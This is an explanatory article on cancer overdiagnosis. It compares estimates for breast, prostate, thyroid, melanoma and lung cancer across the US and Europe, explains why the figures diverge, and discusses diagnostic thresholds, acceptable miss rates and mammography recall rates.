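**Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS)** consists of abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts of the breast. Without treatment, some cases would become invasive cancer, but many would not. According to the modelling study *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis* (2026), doctors always treat DCIS, so every overdiagnosed case is also overtreated.

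Whether ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) is called a cancer is partly a matter of naming, but it changes the overdiagnosis rate. Ryser and colleagues count it as one. DCIS makes up about 20% of the cancers found by screening, and they note that 70% to 80% of cases probably grow very slowly or not at all. Those cases alone would make about 15% of screen-detected cancers overdiagnosed, which matches their estimate for DCIS and invasive cancer together. They suggest that overdiagnosis of invasive breast cancer may therefore be rare. But their estimate would then include almost no older women with invasive tumours who die of something else first, and they did not model the two diseases separately.

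Whether a cancer is overdiagnosed depends on the patient as well as the tumour. Suppose a man of 78 has a slow prostate cancer that would take 20 years on average to cause symptoms (s = 0.05), and his yearly risk of dying from other causes is 5%. The formula gives a 50% chance that the cancer is overdiagnosed. For a man of 55 with the same tumour and a yearly risk of 0.5%, the chance is 9%, even though a pathologist would see no difference between the two biopsies.

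*Screening and overdiagnosis* (2015) explains that "overdiagnosis" originally referred to finding a disease that was inconsequential by its nature, whoever had it. Under the modern meaning, even an aggressive cancer is overdiagnosed if the patient dies in a car crash a month after the scan. Nobody could have foreseen the crash, but a doctor can tell a man of 78 before any test that a slow-growing cancer may never matter to him. Harmless prostate cancers are also very common. Autopsy studies suggest that 30% to 70% of men over 60 have cancer in the prostate, while Welch and Black put the lifetime risk of dying from it or having it spread at about 4%.

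**A tiny pulmonary embolism**, a blood clot in an artery of the lung, doesn't fit the screening definitions, because patients usually have the scan when something is wrong. Zwaan and Singh nonetheless include pulmonary embolism among the diseases with high rates of overdiagnosis. Suppose a man with chest pain has a CT scan, and it shows a clot too small for an older scanner to detect. If the clot caused the pain, the diagnosis is correct and may be useful. If the pain came from a strained muscle and the clot would have dissolved unnoticed, the diagnosis is both an overdiagnosis and a misdiagnosis, because his doctors have explained the pain wrongly. If the apparent clot is a flaw in the image, it is a false positive. His doctors may be unable to tell which of these is true, and will probably prescribe blood thinners, which can cause bleeding.

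The formula doesn't help much here because it assumes a disease that takes years to cause symptoms. A rise in diagnoses after hospitals bought better scanners wouldn't show whether patients were overdiagnosed either. Carter (2017) argues in *Overdiagnosis* that to infer overdiagnosis, researchers need to know whether the diagnoses did patients more good or harm, not just how many there were.

### Why accuracy studies reward overdiagnosis

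Studies of diagnostic accuracy usually treat the biopsy as the reference standard. An overdiagnosed cancer is a real cancer under the microscope, so it counts as a true positive. Finding it raises the measured sensitivity of a doctor or AI system without lowering specificity.

Suppose 100 people in a study have cancer, and 20 of the cancers are harmless. One radiologist finds 76 of the 80 dangerous cancers and 4 of the harmless ones, a sensitivity of 80%. Another finds 72 of the dangerous cancers and all 20 harmless ones, a sensitivity of 92%. The second radiologist looks much better on sensitivity, but missed twice as many dangerous cancers and exposed five times as many people to pointless treatment.

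Something similar may have happened on a small scale in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (2026), a study of prostate biopsies. The AI system flagged all 109 slides that contained cancer (100% sensitivity), while the consensus of 11 pathologists identified 107 (98.2%). The two slides the pathologists missed contained small patches of low-grade cancer, the sort most likely to be harmless. Finding them could still have been useful, because a biopsy samples only part of the prostate and a worse tumour may lie nearby. The study counted both as successes for the AI system but did not show whether either patient would have benefited.

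Moynihan and colleagues criticise evaluations in general for measuring how well a test detects a disease rather than how well it detects the stages that matter to patients. Researchers could report sensitivity separately for low-grade and high-grade cancers. This would help expose a difference like the one between the two radiologists, but it wouldn't remove the problem, because a tumour's grade is only an indication of what the tumour would have done.

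### Whether overdiagnosis is an error

The National Academies exclude overdiagnosis from diagnostic error, partly because a doctor who treats a harmless cancer has still followed the best available knowledge. They also don't count a diagnosis made under a widened disease definition as an error, as long as it agrees with accepted guidelines. Another argument for excluding overdiagnosis is practical. Reviewers find misdiagnoses by reading individual records, and an overdiagnosed patient's record looks like the record of a patient whose doctors caught the cancer in time. Adding overdiagnosis to an error rate would therefore mix cases that reviewers have identified with a statistical estimate that can vary several-fold depending on the method.

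Overdiagnosis arguably fits the National Academies' definition of diagnostic error, which takes the patient's point of view. A woman who is told that her cancer is dangerous when it isn't has arguably not received the accurate explanation that the definition calls for. The physician Gordon Schiff, quoted in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *'Conservative diagnosis' means judicious testing to avoid potential harm*, sees overdiagnosis and missed diagnosis as "two sides of the same coin". Doctors who order more tests for fear of missing a disease will also find more harmless disease, and a health system that counts only missed cases gives them a reason to keep testing.

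The National Academies regard unnecessary testing as a failure of the diagnostic process. But if a doctor orders a needless scan and a surgeon then removes a harmless tumour, the diagnosis was correct, so their terms would make the operation the result of a near miss, which is a strange way to describe a case where the patient had unnecessary surgery.

Zwaan and Singh count a wrong diagnosis as an error, but not the diagnosis of a real disease that would never have caused harm. This is the better rule for counting errors, provided that researchers also count overdiagnosis and report it separately. Reviewers can still judge the decision to test. For example, screening a 90-year-old man for prostate cancer can be a mistake given the evidence available at the time, whatever the test finds.

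## How much cancer is overdiagnosed in the United States and Europe

Published studies estimate that almost none of the lung cancers found by CT scans in a large US trial were overdiagnosed, compared with more than 70% of the thyroid cancers diagnosed in American women. For breast and prostate cancer, estimates depend heavily on the method used. Researchers have estimated that 3.7% of breast cancers found by screening in England were overdiagnosed and 33% in Slovenia, though both countries screen women of similar ages.

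### Breast cancer in the United States

If mammograms catch dangerous cancers sooner, early-stage diagnoses should rise, and late-stage diagnoses should eventually fall by about as much. Bleyer and Welch (2012), in *Effect of Three Decades of Screening Mammography on Breast-Cancer Incidence*, looked for both changes in registries covering about 10% of the US population.

| Cases a year per 100,000 women aged 40 and over | 1976–78 | 2006–08 | Change |
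|---|---|---|---|
| Early stage | 112 | 234 | +122 |
| Late stage | 102 | 94 | −8 |
| All | 214 | 328 | +114 |

Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), which doctors seldom found before mammography, makes up 50 of the 122 extra early cases. Assuming breast cancer was equally common throughout the period, only eight of the 122 would have reached a late stage, and the other 114 were overdiagnosed.

Bleyer and Welch then removed a temporary rise caused by hormone replacement therapy and assumed that breast cancer was becoming 0.25% more common each year, the trend among women under 40, who seldom have mammograms. Their best guess was that more than 70,000 women were overdiagnosed in 2008, or 31% of all women aged 40 and over diagnosed with breast cancer that year. Doubling the assumed growth to 0.5% a year lowered the share to 26%, and also using the highest late-stage rate on record as the starting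 point lowered it to 22%.

The assumed growth rate largely determines how much harm and how much good screening appears to do. At 0.25% a year, the 214 cases in the table would have become about 231 after 30 years without screening, which leaves about 30% of the 328 as excess. At 1% a year, they would have become 288, and the excess shrinks to 12%. Critics such as the radiologist Daniel Kopans argue that US breast cancer had been rising by about 1% a year for decades before mammography. At that rate, late-stage cases would have risen from 102 to about 137 without screening, so the 94 observed would be a fall of nearly a third instead of 8%. Women under 40 are a doubtful guide to the growth rate, because their cancers needn't follow the same trend as those of older women.

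The 31% is a share of all breast cancers, including those that women found themselves. Screening can overdiagnose only the cancers it finds, so the rate among those cancers is higher. If screening found 60% of all breast cancers, for example, about half of the cancers it found would have been overdiagnosed.

Ryser and colleagues estimated a far lower rate for American women, with 15.4% of screen-detected breast cancers overdiagnosed (95% range about 9% to 27%). The share rose from 11.5% at age 50 to 23.6% at age 74. About a third of the overdiagnosed cancers would never have progressed, according to a summary in *Overdetection of Breast Cancer*. Their model relied on assumptions about how tumours grow, but didn't require a guess about what national rates would have been without mammograms.

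### The UK panel's two percentages

Randomised trials avoid the problem of background trends, because the women in both groups live in the same place at the same time. In 2012 an independent UK panel chaired by the epidemiologist Michael Marmot relied on three trials, including the Malmö trial, that had not offered screening to the control group when the trial ended.

The panel is quoted as saying that 11% of breast cancers are overdiagnosed, and also that 19% are. Both figures come from the same trials but use different denominators. The 19% is a share of the cancers diagnosed in invited women while they were being screened. The 11% is a share of all cancers diagnosed in those women over the whole follow-up, including many that appeared after screening had stopped. Including those later cancers lowers the percentage but doesn't change the number of women overdiagnosed.

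Overdiagnosis estimates are harder to misread when given per woman invited to screening. AuntMinnie's *U.K. panel seeks to end confusion on breast screening* reports that the panel estimated 129 overdiagnosed cancers for every 10,000 women invited from age 50 and followed for 20 years, or slightly more than 1%. The panel also estimated that screening would prevent 43 breast cancer deaths in the same group, so three women would be overdiagnosed for each death prevented.

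### The English case-control study

The lowest of the main estimates comes from Blyuss, Dibden and colleagues (2022), in *A case–control study to evaluate the impact of the breast screening programme*. They compared 57,493 women in England diagnosed with breast cancer in 2010 or 2011 with 105,653 women of the same age and area who had not been diagnosed. They worked out how the chance of a diagnosis changed with the time since a woman's last mammogram.

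In the first year after screening, women's odds of a diagnosis were 2.34 times those of women who had never attended. In the second year they were only 0.40 times those of women who had never attended, because screening had already found cancers that would otherwise have appeared then. The odds returned to those of unscreened women after about seven years. Any overdiagnosis is the early surplus of diagnoses minus the later deficit, added up from age 50 to age 77.

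That left 679 extra cancers per 100,000 women attending every screen, or 9.5% of screen-detected cancers. But women who accept screening may already be at higher risk, for instance because they are better off on average. More than nine years after their last mammogram, women who had attended screening were 1.05 times as likely to have breast cancer diagnosed as women who had never attended. Blyuss and colleagues reasoned that a mammogram couldn't cause extra diagnoses so much later, so they treated the 1.05 as a difference in underlying risk and divided all their results by it. This reduced the excess to 261 per 100,000, or 3.7% of screen-detected cancers (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 17.4%).

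A 5% correction removed more than 60% of the overdiagnosis. The confidence interval for the correction itself runs from 0.99 to 1.11, so the data are compatible with no correction at all. The paper also seems to contain an arithmetic error. Its yearly figures add up to a difference of 225 per 100,000, and the 261 appears to result from two swapped digits. Fixing this error would make the share about 3.2%, a trivial change compared with the width of the confidence interval.

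### Why the breast estimates diverge

Using the same denominator removes some of the disagreement, but much of it remains. The panel's estimate is about 13 overdiagnosed cancers per 1,000 women invited to the British programme. The English study's estimate is just under two per 1,000, or just under five without the correction for underlying risk.

The panel accepted that observational studies show overdiagnosis happens, but considered their estimates of its size unreliable. That judgement would apply to both the American and English registry studies. Blyuss and colleagues respond that the panel's trials also have major methodological problems, and that a later analysis of the Malmö trial put overdiagnosis at only 1%. An earlier analysis of that trial put it at 10%, and Welch and Black put it at 16% or 24%, depending on the denominator. Estimates from this one trial range from 1% to 24% despite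 decades of follow-up, so better data alone may not resolve the disagreement.

The same few researchers also appear repeatedly in this debate. Gilbert Welch co-wrote both the 31% estimate and the high estimate from Malmö. Stephen Duffy co-wrote the English study and the earlier argument that no breast trial had followed unscreened women for long enough. Duffy is right that short follow-up exaggerates overdiagnosis. Welch's objection that late-stage disease fell too little to account for the surge in early diagnoses is also serious, and a rising background rate only partly answers it.

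Screening programmes differ too. English women have a mammogram every three years and stop at about 70, while the women in Ryser's model have one every two years until 74. Screening more often and to an older age should both increase overdiagnosis. These differences can't explain the 33% share in Slovenia, which Vratanar and Pohar Perme estimated in 2026 by modelling a programme for women under 70.

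The 31% is the least secure of these figures, since assuming less than one extra percentage point of growth a year would remove more than half of it. The 3.7% depends almost as much on one small correction. Ryser's 15% depends on neither the growth assumption nor the correction, and its range includes the panel's 19% and the English study's uncorrected 9.5%, though those two figures have different denominators. The 15% is probably the best single estimate for women screened every two years, but the Slovenian result is a reason not to be too confident in it.

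The number of women overdiagnosed for each death prevented varies just as much, because estimates of deaths prevented also differ. The panel estimated three, while the cohort study *Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening* found 1.25. The study also cites a European working group whose figures imply about one overdiagnosed woman for every two deaths prevented. Bleyer and Welch would expect a much higher ratio than any of these, because they attribute most of the fall in breast cancer deaths to better treatment. They point out that deaths fell by 28% in women aged 40 and over but by 42% in younger women, who mostly had no mammograms.

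### Trials of monitoring DCIS

A few trials have begun to find out how much DCIS stays harmless, by monitoring women instead of operating.

The American COMET trial assigned 957 women with low- or intermediate-grade DCIS to monitoring or standard surgery. After two years, 4.2% of the monitored women and 5.9% of the surgery group had been diagnosed with invasive cancer in the same breast, according to *The Canadian Breast Cancer Symposium 2025*. Monitoring thus did no worse over this short period. Surgery hardly causes invasive cancer, but when surgeons remove DCIS, pathologists sometimes find an invasive tumour next to it that the biopsy missed, which would explain the surgery group's higher figure. Similar tumours must have been present but undetected in the monitored group, because no one had removed and examined the tissue.

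Thorat (2025), in *COMETgazing*, argues from this that some invasive breast cancers are overdiagnosed too, because the hidden tumours in the monitored women should otherwise have become apparent. The evidence for this is thin. The difference between the groups is only a handful of women and could be due to chance, and only 264 of the 473 women assigned to surgery had it. Two years of follow-up is also very short. Thorat notes that in an earlier trial, DCIS that became invasive after surgery alone took a median of 4.9 years to do so.

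The Japanese LORETTA trial has followed women for longer. All of them took tamoxifen, a hormone-blocking drug, and none had surgery at the start. *Imaging Ductal Carcinoma In Situ in the Era of De-Escalation* reports that an estimated 9.8% had invasive cancer in the same breast after five years (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 16.1%), above the 7% the researchers had set as acceptable. Some of these women may have had invasive cancer from the beginning. According to *Leveraging endocrine sensitivity in ER-positive DCIS*, a tumour missed at biopsy will later look like progression.

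About nine in ten women in LORETTA had not developed invasive cancer within five years, but that doesn't mean nine in ten were overdiagnosed. The drug may have kept some tumours from progressing, others may progress later, and the trial excluded high-grade DCIS, the most dangerous kind. European evidence will take longer. The British LORIS trial stopped recruiting after 187 women, partly because *Low-risk DCIS. What is it?* found that British pathologists were classing fewer cases as low-grade. The LORD trial has since widened its criteria to include intermediate-grade disease.

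### Prostate cancer: the European trial

Screening for prostate cancer starts with a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that the prostate makes. The main European trial assigned 162,236 men aged 55 to 69 in eight countries either to repeated PSA tests, usually every four years, or to no invitation. Roobol, de Vos and colleagues (2025), in *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening*, report the results after a median of 23 years:

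- Deaths from prostate cancer were 13% lower in the screening group, which is 2.2 fewer deaths per 1,000 men.
- The rate of prostate cancer diagnosis was 30% higher. Sensible Medicine's *The PSA Screening Test and Humility* gives the difference as 27 extra cases per 1,000 men.
- One death was prevented for every 456 men invited (95% confidence interval 306 to 943) and for every 12 men diagnosed (8 to 26).

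The 12 are the extra diagnoses for each death prevented (27 divided by 2.2). About 14% of the screening group were diagnosed with prostate cancer, so doctors made over 60 diagnoses in total for each death prevented. Most of those men would have been diagnosed at some point without screening. Reports often say that doctors must diagnose 12 men to save one, which makes screening sound more efficient than it was.

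The ASCO Post's *Extended ERSPC Analysis Demonstrates Long-Term Mortality Benefit of PSA Screening* also cites the fact that only 24% of biopsies found cancer as a sign of overdiagnosis. But the other 76% followed false positives, which are not overdiagnosis.

The 12 extra men diagnosed for each death prevented may not all be overdiagnosed. After nine years, doctors had diagnosed prostate cancer in 8.2% of the screening group and 4.8% of the control group, according to *Prostate Cancer Screening in Contemporary Era*. By 23 years the gap had narrowed to about 14% and 12%, and the number of extra diagnoses per death prevented had fallen to 12, from 18 at 16 years. It may fall further, because half of the men had their last screening test in the final eight years of follow-up. However, some men in the control group arranged their own PSA tests, so comparing the two groups misses some of the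 overdiagnosis.

Most men in the control group of the main US prostate screening trial had PSA tests, so the trial provides little evidence about overdiagnosis, and American estimates depend on models. Gerrit Draisma and colleagues compared three models in 2009 and estimated that 23% to 42% of screen-detected prostate cancers in the United States were overdiagnosed.

### Prostate cancer: the British trial and the dispute over it

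The British CAP trial, which covered more than 400,000 men aged 50 to 69, tested a single invitation to a PSA test. About 36% of those invited took the test. After 15 years, 7.08% of the invited men had been diagnosed with prostate cancer, compared with 6.94% of the control group. That is 1.4 extra diagnoses per 1,000 men for 0.9 fewer deaths, a ratio of about 1.6 to one, compared with 12 to one in the European trial. Both differences in CAP are so small that the true ratio could be quite different, but a lower ratio makes sense because one test finds fewer harmless cancers than several, and the control group had 15 years to catch up in diagnoses.

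The trial's own researchers put overdiagnosis at one in six of the cancers found by the test, according to the University of Bristol's *Screening with a PSA test has a small impact*. Brentnall, Rebolj and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Age on Prostate Cancer Overdiagnosis Using Long‐Term Follow‐Up*, have since reanalysed the published results. Their basic calculation is short:

- Excess share = (diagnosed in the invited group − diagnosed in the control group) ÷ cancers found at the screen

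The test led to a diagnosis in 1.19% of invited men, so the excess of 0.14 percentage points is 11.7% of the cancers found through the test (0.14 ÷ 1.19; 95% confidence interval 0% to 26.7%). The same calculation would have given about 80% after five years and 40% after ten, because the control group had not yet caught up in diagnoses.

The 11.7% figure excludes deaths from other causes. Brentnall and colleagues added them back using English death rates. Their results depend heavily on age, because a man's chance of dying within 15 years rises from 10% at age 50 to 89% at age 80. Their estimates are far lower than those from the model that the UK National Screening Committee, which advises British governments, used when it reconsidered prostate screening.

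| Age when screening finds the cancer | Brentnall and colleagues | Committee's model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16% | 28% |
| About 60 | 20% | 50% |
| 70 | 32% | 82% |
| 80 | 58% | – |

The figures for ages 50 and 70 in the last column come from a 2025 version of the model, as Brentnall and colleagues quote it. The 50% comes from the UK National Screening Committee's *Prostate Cancer Screening Economic Model* (2026). Brentnall and colleagues call the earlier figures "substantial overestimates". The committee in effect replies that its model almost exactly reproduced the European trial's 23-year results for deaths and overdiagnosis. But the excess of diagnoses in the European trial is still shrinking, so matching it doesn't show that the model is right about lifetime overdiagnosis.

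The British reanalysis also has weaknesses. PSA testing in the control group would make the excess look too small, and in the worst case Brentnall and colleagues consider, the 11.7% would become 20%. They also assume that the excess share, before accounting for deaths from other causes, is the same at every age. At the top of the confidence interval, overdiagnosis at about age 60 would be roughly a third. Reaching the committee's estimate of half would require both that and a good deal of testing in the control group, so the lower figures look closer to the truth for a single test. Repeated tests would find cancers earlier in their growth, which would raise the share.

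The committee's document also says that about 80% of men with screen-detected prostate cancer have a disease that could safely be left alone, and that they "will therefore receive treatment they do not need". The 80% figure is hard to reconcile with the 50% from the committee's own model, and the claim about treatment doesn't account for how treatment has changed. Brentnall and colleagues report that about 8% of men with low-risk prostate cancer in England and Wales had surgery or radiotherapy in 2021, and most of the others would have had regular checks. But Cancer Research UK's *UK NSC recommends targeted prostate cancer screening* (2026) cites a trial in which over 60% of monitored men had moved to active treatment after 15 years, some because the cancer had grown and others because of anxiety. The side effects can last, with 36% to 50% of men having erectile problems and 5% to 13% unable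 to control their bladder six years after surgery or radiotherapy.

In May 2026 the committee advised against general prostate screening, mainly because of overdiagnosis. It recommended PSA tests every two years only for men aged 45 to 61 who have both a harmful change in the BRCA2 gene and a family history of certain cancers, because their tumours are more likely to grow fast. The government accepted this for England in June.

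Several experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to 23 year follow up data* think screening does less harm today than it did in the old trials, because doctors now use MRI scans to decide who needs a biopsy. Derek Rosario, a surgeon who advises the committee, answers that nobody has yet shown that screening with MRI prevents as many deaths. A large British trial called TRANSFORM is meant to test modern methods, but judging by CAP, it will need at least 15 years of follow-up to measure overdiagnosis well.

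### Thyroid cancer and melanoma

No country in Europe or North America screens the general public for thyroid cancer, but doctors find small thyroid cancers when they examine the neck with ultrasound or scan it for another reason. Louise Davies and Gilbert Welch reported in 2014 that US diagnoses roughly tripled between 1975 and 2009, from 4.9 to 14.3 per 100,000 people a year, while deaths stayed at about 0.5 per 100,000.

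A real epidemic could produce the same pattern if treatment had improved at exactly the pace needed to cancel it out, but that is unlikely. The patients' ages also point to overdiagnosis. Thyroid cancer used to become steadily more common with age, but the new cases are concentrated in middle-aged people, especially women, who have more scans. In 2016 Salvatore Vaccarella and colleagues at the International Agency for Research on Cancer used the earlier age pattern to estimate how many cases to expect. They attributed 70% to 80% of thyroid cancers in women in the United States, Italy and France between 2003 and 2007 to overdiagnosis, and about half in the Nordic countries, England and Scotland.

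These shares are far higher than any of the breast cancer estimates, even though the denominator includes thyroid cancers that patients noticed themselves. Some of the rise may still reflect a real increase in disease. A US analysis from 2017 found that thyroid cancer deaths had risen by about 1% a year, which overdiagnosis can't explain.

Melanoma has followed a similar course, with US diagnoses about six times as common as in the 1970s and far less change in deaths. Adewole Adamson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that about 60% of the melanomas diagnosed in white Americans in 2014 were overdiagnosed. This estimate is less certain than the one for thyroid cancer, because sun exposure has also changed and newer drugs have lowered the death rate.

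### Lung cancer

The US National Lung Screening Trial gave about 53,000 current and former heavy smokers three annual screens, by either CT scan or chest X-ray. After a median of 6.4 years, the CT group had 120 more lung cancers than the X-ray group. This excess was 18.5% of the 649 cancers the CT scans found, a figure that became the standard estimate of overdiagnosis in lung screening.

After 11.3 years the totals were 1,701 in the CT group and 1,681 in the X-ray group. The excess had shrunk to 20 cancers, or 3% of those found by CT, so nearly all of the apparent overdiagnosis had been lead time. The 3% is uncertain, because the confidence interval around the two totals allows an excess of over 20%. X-rays may also have found some harmless cancers in the comparison group, which would hide overdiagnosis by CT.

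European trials compared CT with no screening. In the Dutch and Belgian NELSON trial, the estimated share of screen-detected cancers that were overdiagnosed fell from about 20% after ten years to 9% after 11. Such a steep drop in one year is a sign that the estimate rests on few cancers. The estimate from a much smaller Danish trial was 67%, with a confidence interval from 37% to 95%. The larger trials are more reliable, and they suggest that overdiagnosis is a smaller problem in heavy smokers than early reports implied. This may not hold for people who have never smoked, because they tend to get slower-growing lung cancers.

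### The estimates side by side

| Cancer and place | Source | Method | Denominator | Overdiagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, US | Bleyer and Welch | Registry trends | All breast cancers, women 40 and over, 2008 | 31% (22–26% on assumptions kinder to screening) |
| Breast, US | Ryser and colleagues | Model of screening records | Screen-detected cancers | 15.4% (11.5% at age 50, 23.6% at 74) |
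| Breast, UK | Independent panel | Three trials | Cancers diagnosed during the screening years | 19% |
| Breast, UK | Independent panel | Same three trials | Cancers diagnosed over the whole follow-up | 11% |
| Breast, England | Blyuss and colleagues | Case-control study | Screen-detected cancers | 3.7% (9.5% uncorrected) |
| Breast, Slovenia | Vratanar and Pohar Perme | Model | Screen-detected cancers | 33% |
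| Prostate, eight European countries | Roobol and colleagues | Trial, repeated tests | Deaths prevented | At most about 12 per death, if few controls had tests |
| Prostate, England and Wales | Brentnall and colleagues | Trial, one test | Cancers found by the test | 16% at age 50, 32% at 70, 58% at 80 |
| Prostate, UK | UK National Screening Committee | Model | Screen-detected cancers at age 60 | About 50% |
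| Prostate, US | Draisma and colleagues | Three models | Screen-detected cancers | 23–42% |
| Thyroid, women in the US, Italy and France | Vaccarella and colleagues | Registry age patterns | All thyroid cancers | 70–80% |
| Thyroid, women in the Nordic countries, England and Scotland | Vaccarella and colleagues | Registry age patterns | All thyroid cancers | About 50% |
| Melanoma, white Americans | Adamson and colleagues | Registry trends | All melanomas, 2014 | About 60% |
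| Lung, US | National Lung Screening Trial | Trial, CT against X-ray | Cancers found by CT | 18.5% after 6 years, 3% after 11 |
| Lung, Netherlands and Belgium | NELSON | Trial, CT against no screening | Cancers found by CT | 20% after 10 years, 9% after 11 |

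## Balancing missed disease against false alarms

Doctors can miss less disease by following up weaker signs, but they then order more needless tests and find more harmless disease. A doctor's miss rate is therefore partly a choice, and a low rate may mean the doctor is good at recognising the disease or only that the doctor sends more people for tests.

### Thresholds and the accuracy curve

The threshold is the level of suspicion at which a doctor calls a finding positive or orders another test. Suppose a doctor rates every patient's chance of having a disease on a scale from 0 to 100. People without the disease score 40 on average and people with it score 60. The scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of people score within 10 points of their group's average. The groups overlap, so no threshold separates them completely.

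| Threshold | Ill people flagged (sensitivity) | Healthy people flagged (false positives) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 2% |
| 55 | 69% | 7% |
| 50 | 84% | 16% |
| 45 | 93% | 31% |
| 40 | 98% | 50% |

Plotting the second column against the third for every possible threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. Lowering the threshold from 60 to 55 catches another 19% of ill people and flags another 4% of healthy ones. Lowering it from 45 to 40 catches another 4% of ill people and flags another 19% of healthy ones.

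Changing the threshold moves the doctor along the curve, while more skill or a clearer scan lifts the whole curve. If ill people scored 70 on average instead of 60, a threshold of 55 would catch 93% of them and wrongly flag 7% of healthy people. With an average of 60, the doctor could catch 93% only by flagging 31% of healthy people.

Researchers often summarise accuracy as the area under this curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen ill person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. For the first doctor, that chance is 92%. But the area covers every threshold, including ones no doctor would use, so it doesn't show how many ill patients a doctor will miss.

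### When further testing is worthwhile

In 1975, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out where a doctor should set the threshold for treatment. Their method, described in *The threshold model revisited*, compares the expected result of treating with that of not treating. The same reasoning applies to deciding whether to order a thorough work-up, the further tests that settle whether a patient has the disease.

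Let P be the probability that the patient is ill. Let B be the benefit of catching a case, and C the harm of a needless work-up, such as radiation, anxiety or a complication. Testing gains B if the patient is ill and costs C if not, so it is worthwhile when:

- P × B > (1 − P) × C
- P × (B + C) > C
- P > C/(B + C)

If catching a case does 49 times as much good as a needless work-up does harm, the threshold for a work-up is a 1/(49 + 1), or 2%, chance of disease. A doctor who follows the rule will knowingly send home some patients who have the disease, because finding them would mean harming too many others.

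The rule assumes that the work-up finds every case. Doctors often start with a cheaper, less accurate test, and *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* shows how to adjust the threshold for such a test. Suppose a harmless blood test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and only patients who test positive go on to the full work-up. Nine in ten ill patients then gain B, but only one in ten healthy patients suffers C. With the same values of B and C, the test is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above about 0.2%.

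### Acceptable miss rates in emergency medicine

Emergency medicine researchers have used this method for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. According to *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, testing does more harm than good when the probability of a clot is below 1.8%. This implies that finding one clot justifies about 55 needless work-ups. The PERC rule is a list of eight criteria, such as being under 50 and having no one-sided leg swelling. Among patients who met all eight and whose doctors already thought a clot unlikely, 1.4% had one. This is below the 1.8% threshold, though the confidence interval of 0.5% to 3% extends above it.

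For acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, emergency physician Jeffrey Kline's analysis suggested that a 2% miss rate might be acceptable, given the harm of further tests. *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm* contrasts this with a survey in which emergency doctors said they would accept missing less than 1% of serious cardiac events. Under the rule, a 1% threshold means that catching one case is worth 99 needless work-ups, about twice as many as at 2%.

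These miss rates are percentages of the patients whom doctors judge to be safe, not of the patients who have the disease. *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out* tested four risk scores on people with chest pain, and the two percentages differed widely. The scores missed between 3% and 9% of the patients who went on to have a serious cardiac event, but for two of the scores, fewer than 1% of the patients classed as low-risk had one. The estimate that US doctors miss 1.5% of heart attacks is a percentage of all heart attacks, so it doesn't show whether they meet the 2% standard.

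The rate also depends on what counts as a miss. In *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score*, 2.2% of the chest pain patients whom doctors sent home had a cardiac event. The rate falls to 0.5% if only deaths, heart attacks and emergency procedures to reopen an artery count.

A 2% threshold also differs from a 2% miss rate, because the threshold applies to each patient while the miss rate is an average over everyone sent home. If a doctor sends home only patients whose risk is below 2%, most of them will have a risk well below that, and so the average will be below 2% too. A hospital with a 2% miss rate is therefore probably sending home some patients whose risk is above the threshold, and a hospital that misses fewer than 1% isn't necessarily testing too much.

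Doctors may still test more than the rule recommends, because they have their own reasons to fear a missed diagnosis. *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism* attributes some of the heavy testing in the United States to the fear of lawsuits, and says Kline's team developed the PERC rule in response. Doctors can be sued for missing a clot, but few patients sue over a scan they didn't need.

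### Mammography in the United States and Europe

Radiologists must balance missed cancers against false alarms each time they decide whether to recall a woman after a mammogram. Domingo, Hofvind and colleagues compared 5.7 million screening mammograms, taken between 1996 and 2009 from women aged 50 to 69, in *Cross-national comparison of screening mammography accuracy measures in U.S., Norway, and Spain* (2015).

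| | United States | Norway | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists reading each mammogram | Usually one | Two | Two |
| Recommended time between screens | 1–2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Screens leading to a false-positive recall | 8.7% | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 screens | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Recalls for each cancer found | 20.3 | 6.1 | 10.2 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 screens | 0.9 within 12 months | 1.8 within 24 months | 1.1 within 24 months |
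| Sensitivity | 83.1% | 75.5% | 79.0% |

American radiologists have a higher reported sensitivity than European ones and raise two to three times as many false alarms. The sensitivities aren't comparable, though, because missed cancers were counted over two years in the European countries and over one in the United States. *Interval cancers in the NHS breast cancer screening programme* (Bennett, Sellars and Moss, 2011) reports British rates of 0.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the first year after a clear mammogram and 1.13 in the second. If Norway's interval cancers were spread over the two years in the same way, its sensitivity on a 12-month count would be about 90%, higher than the American figure.

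That calculation somewhat favors Norway, because two-thirds of the American screens took place within 18 months of the previous one, leaving less time for new cancers to grow large enough to find. *Comparing sensitivity and specificity of screening mammography* (2015) allowed for the time since the last screen and found that American and Danish women had the same chance of having a symptomless cancer detected. At repeat screens, 8.4% of American women without cancer had a false alarm, compared with about 1% in the two Danish regions studied. If the Danish radiologists had differed only in using a stricter threshold for recall, they would probably have missed more cancers, so the Danish system seems to have been more accurate as well as more cautious about recalling women.

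The recall gap has since narrowed but remains wide. The latest national benchmarks, in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023), are based on 2.3 million American screens from 2011 to 2018. Radiologists recalled 10.3% of women after ordinary digital mammograms and 8.3% after tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional version that most US centres now have. They found 5.3 cancers per 1,000 screens with digital mammography and 5.8 with tomosynthesis. With either technique, another 0.8 per 1,000 were diagnosed within a year.

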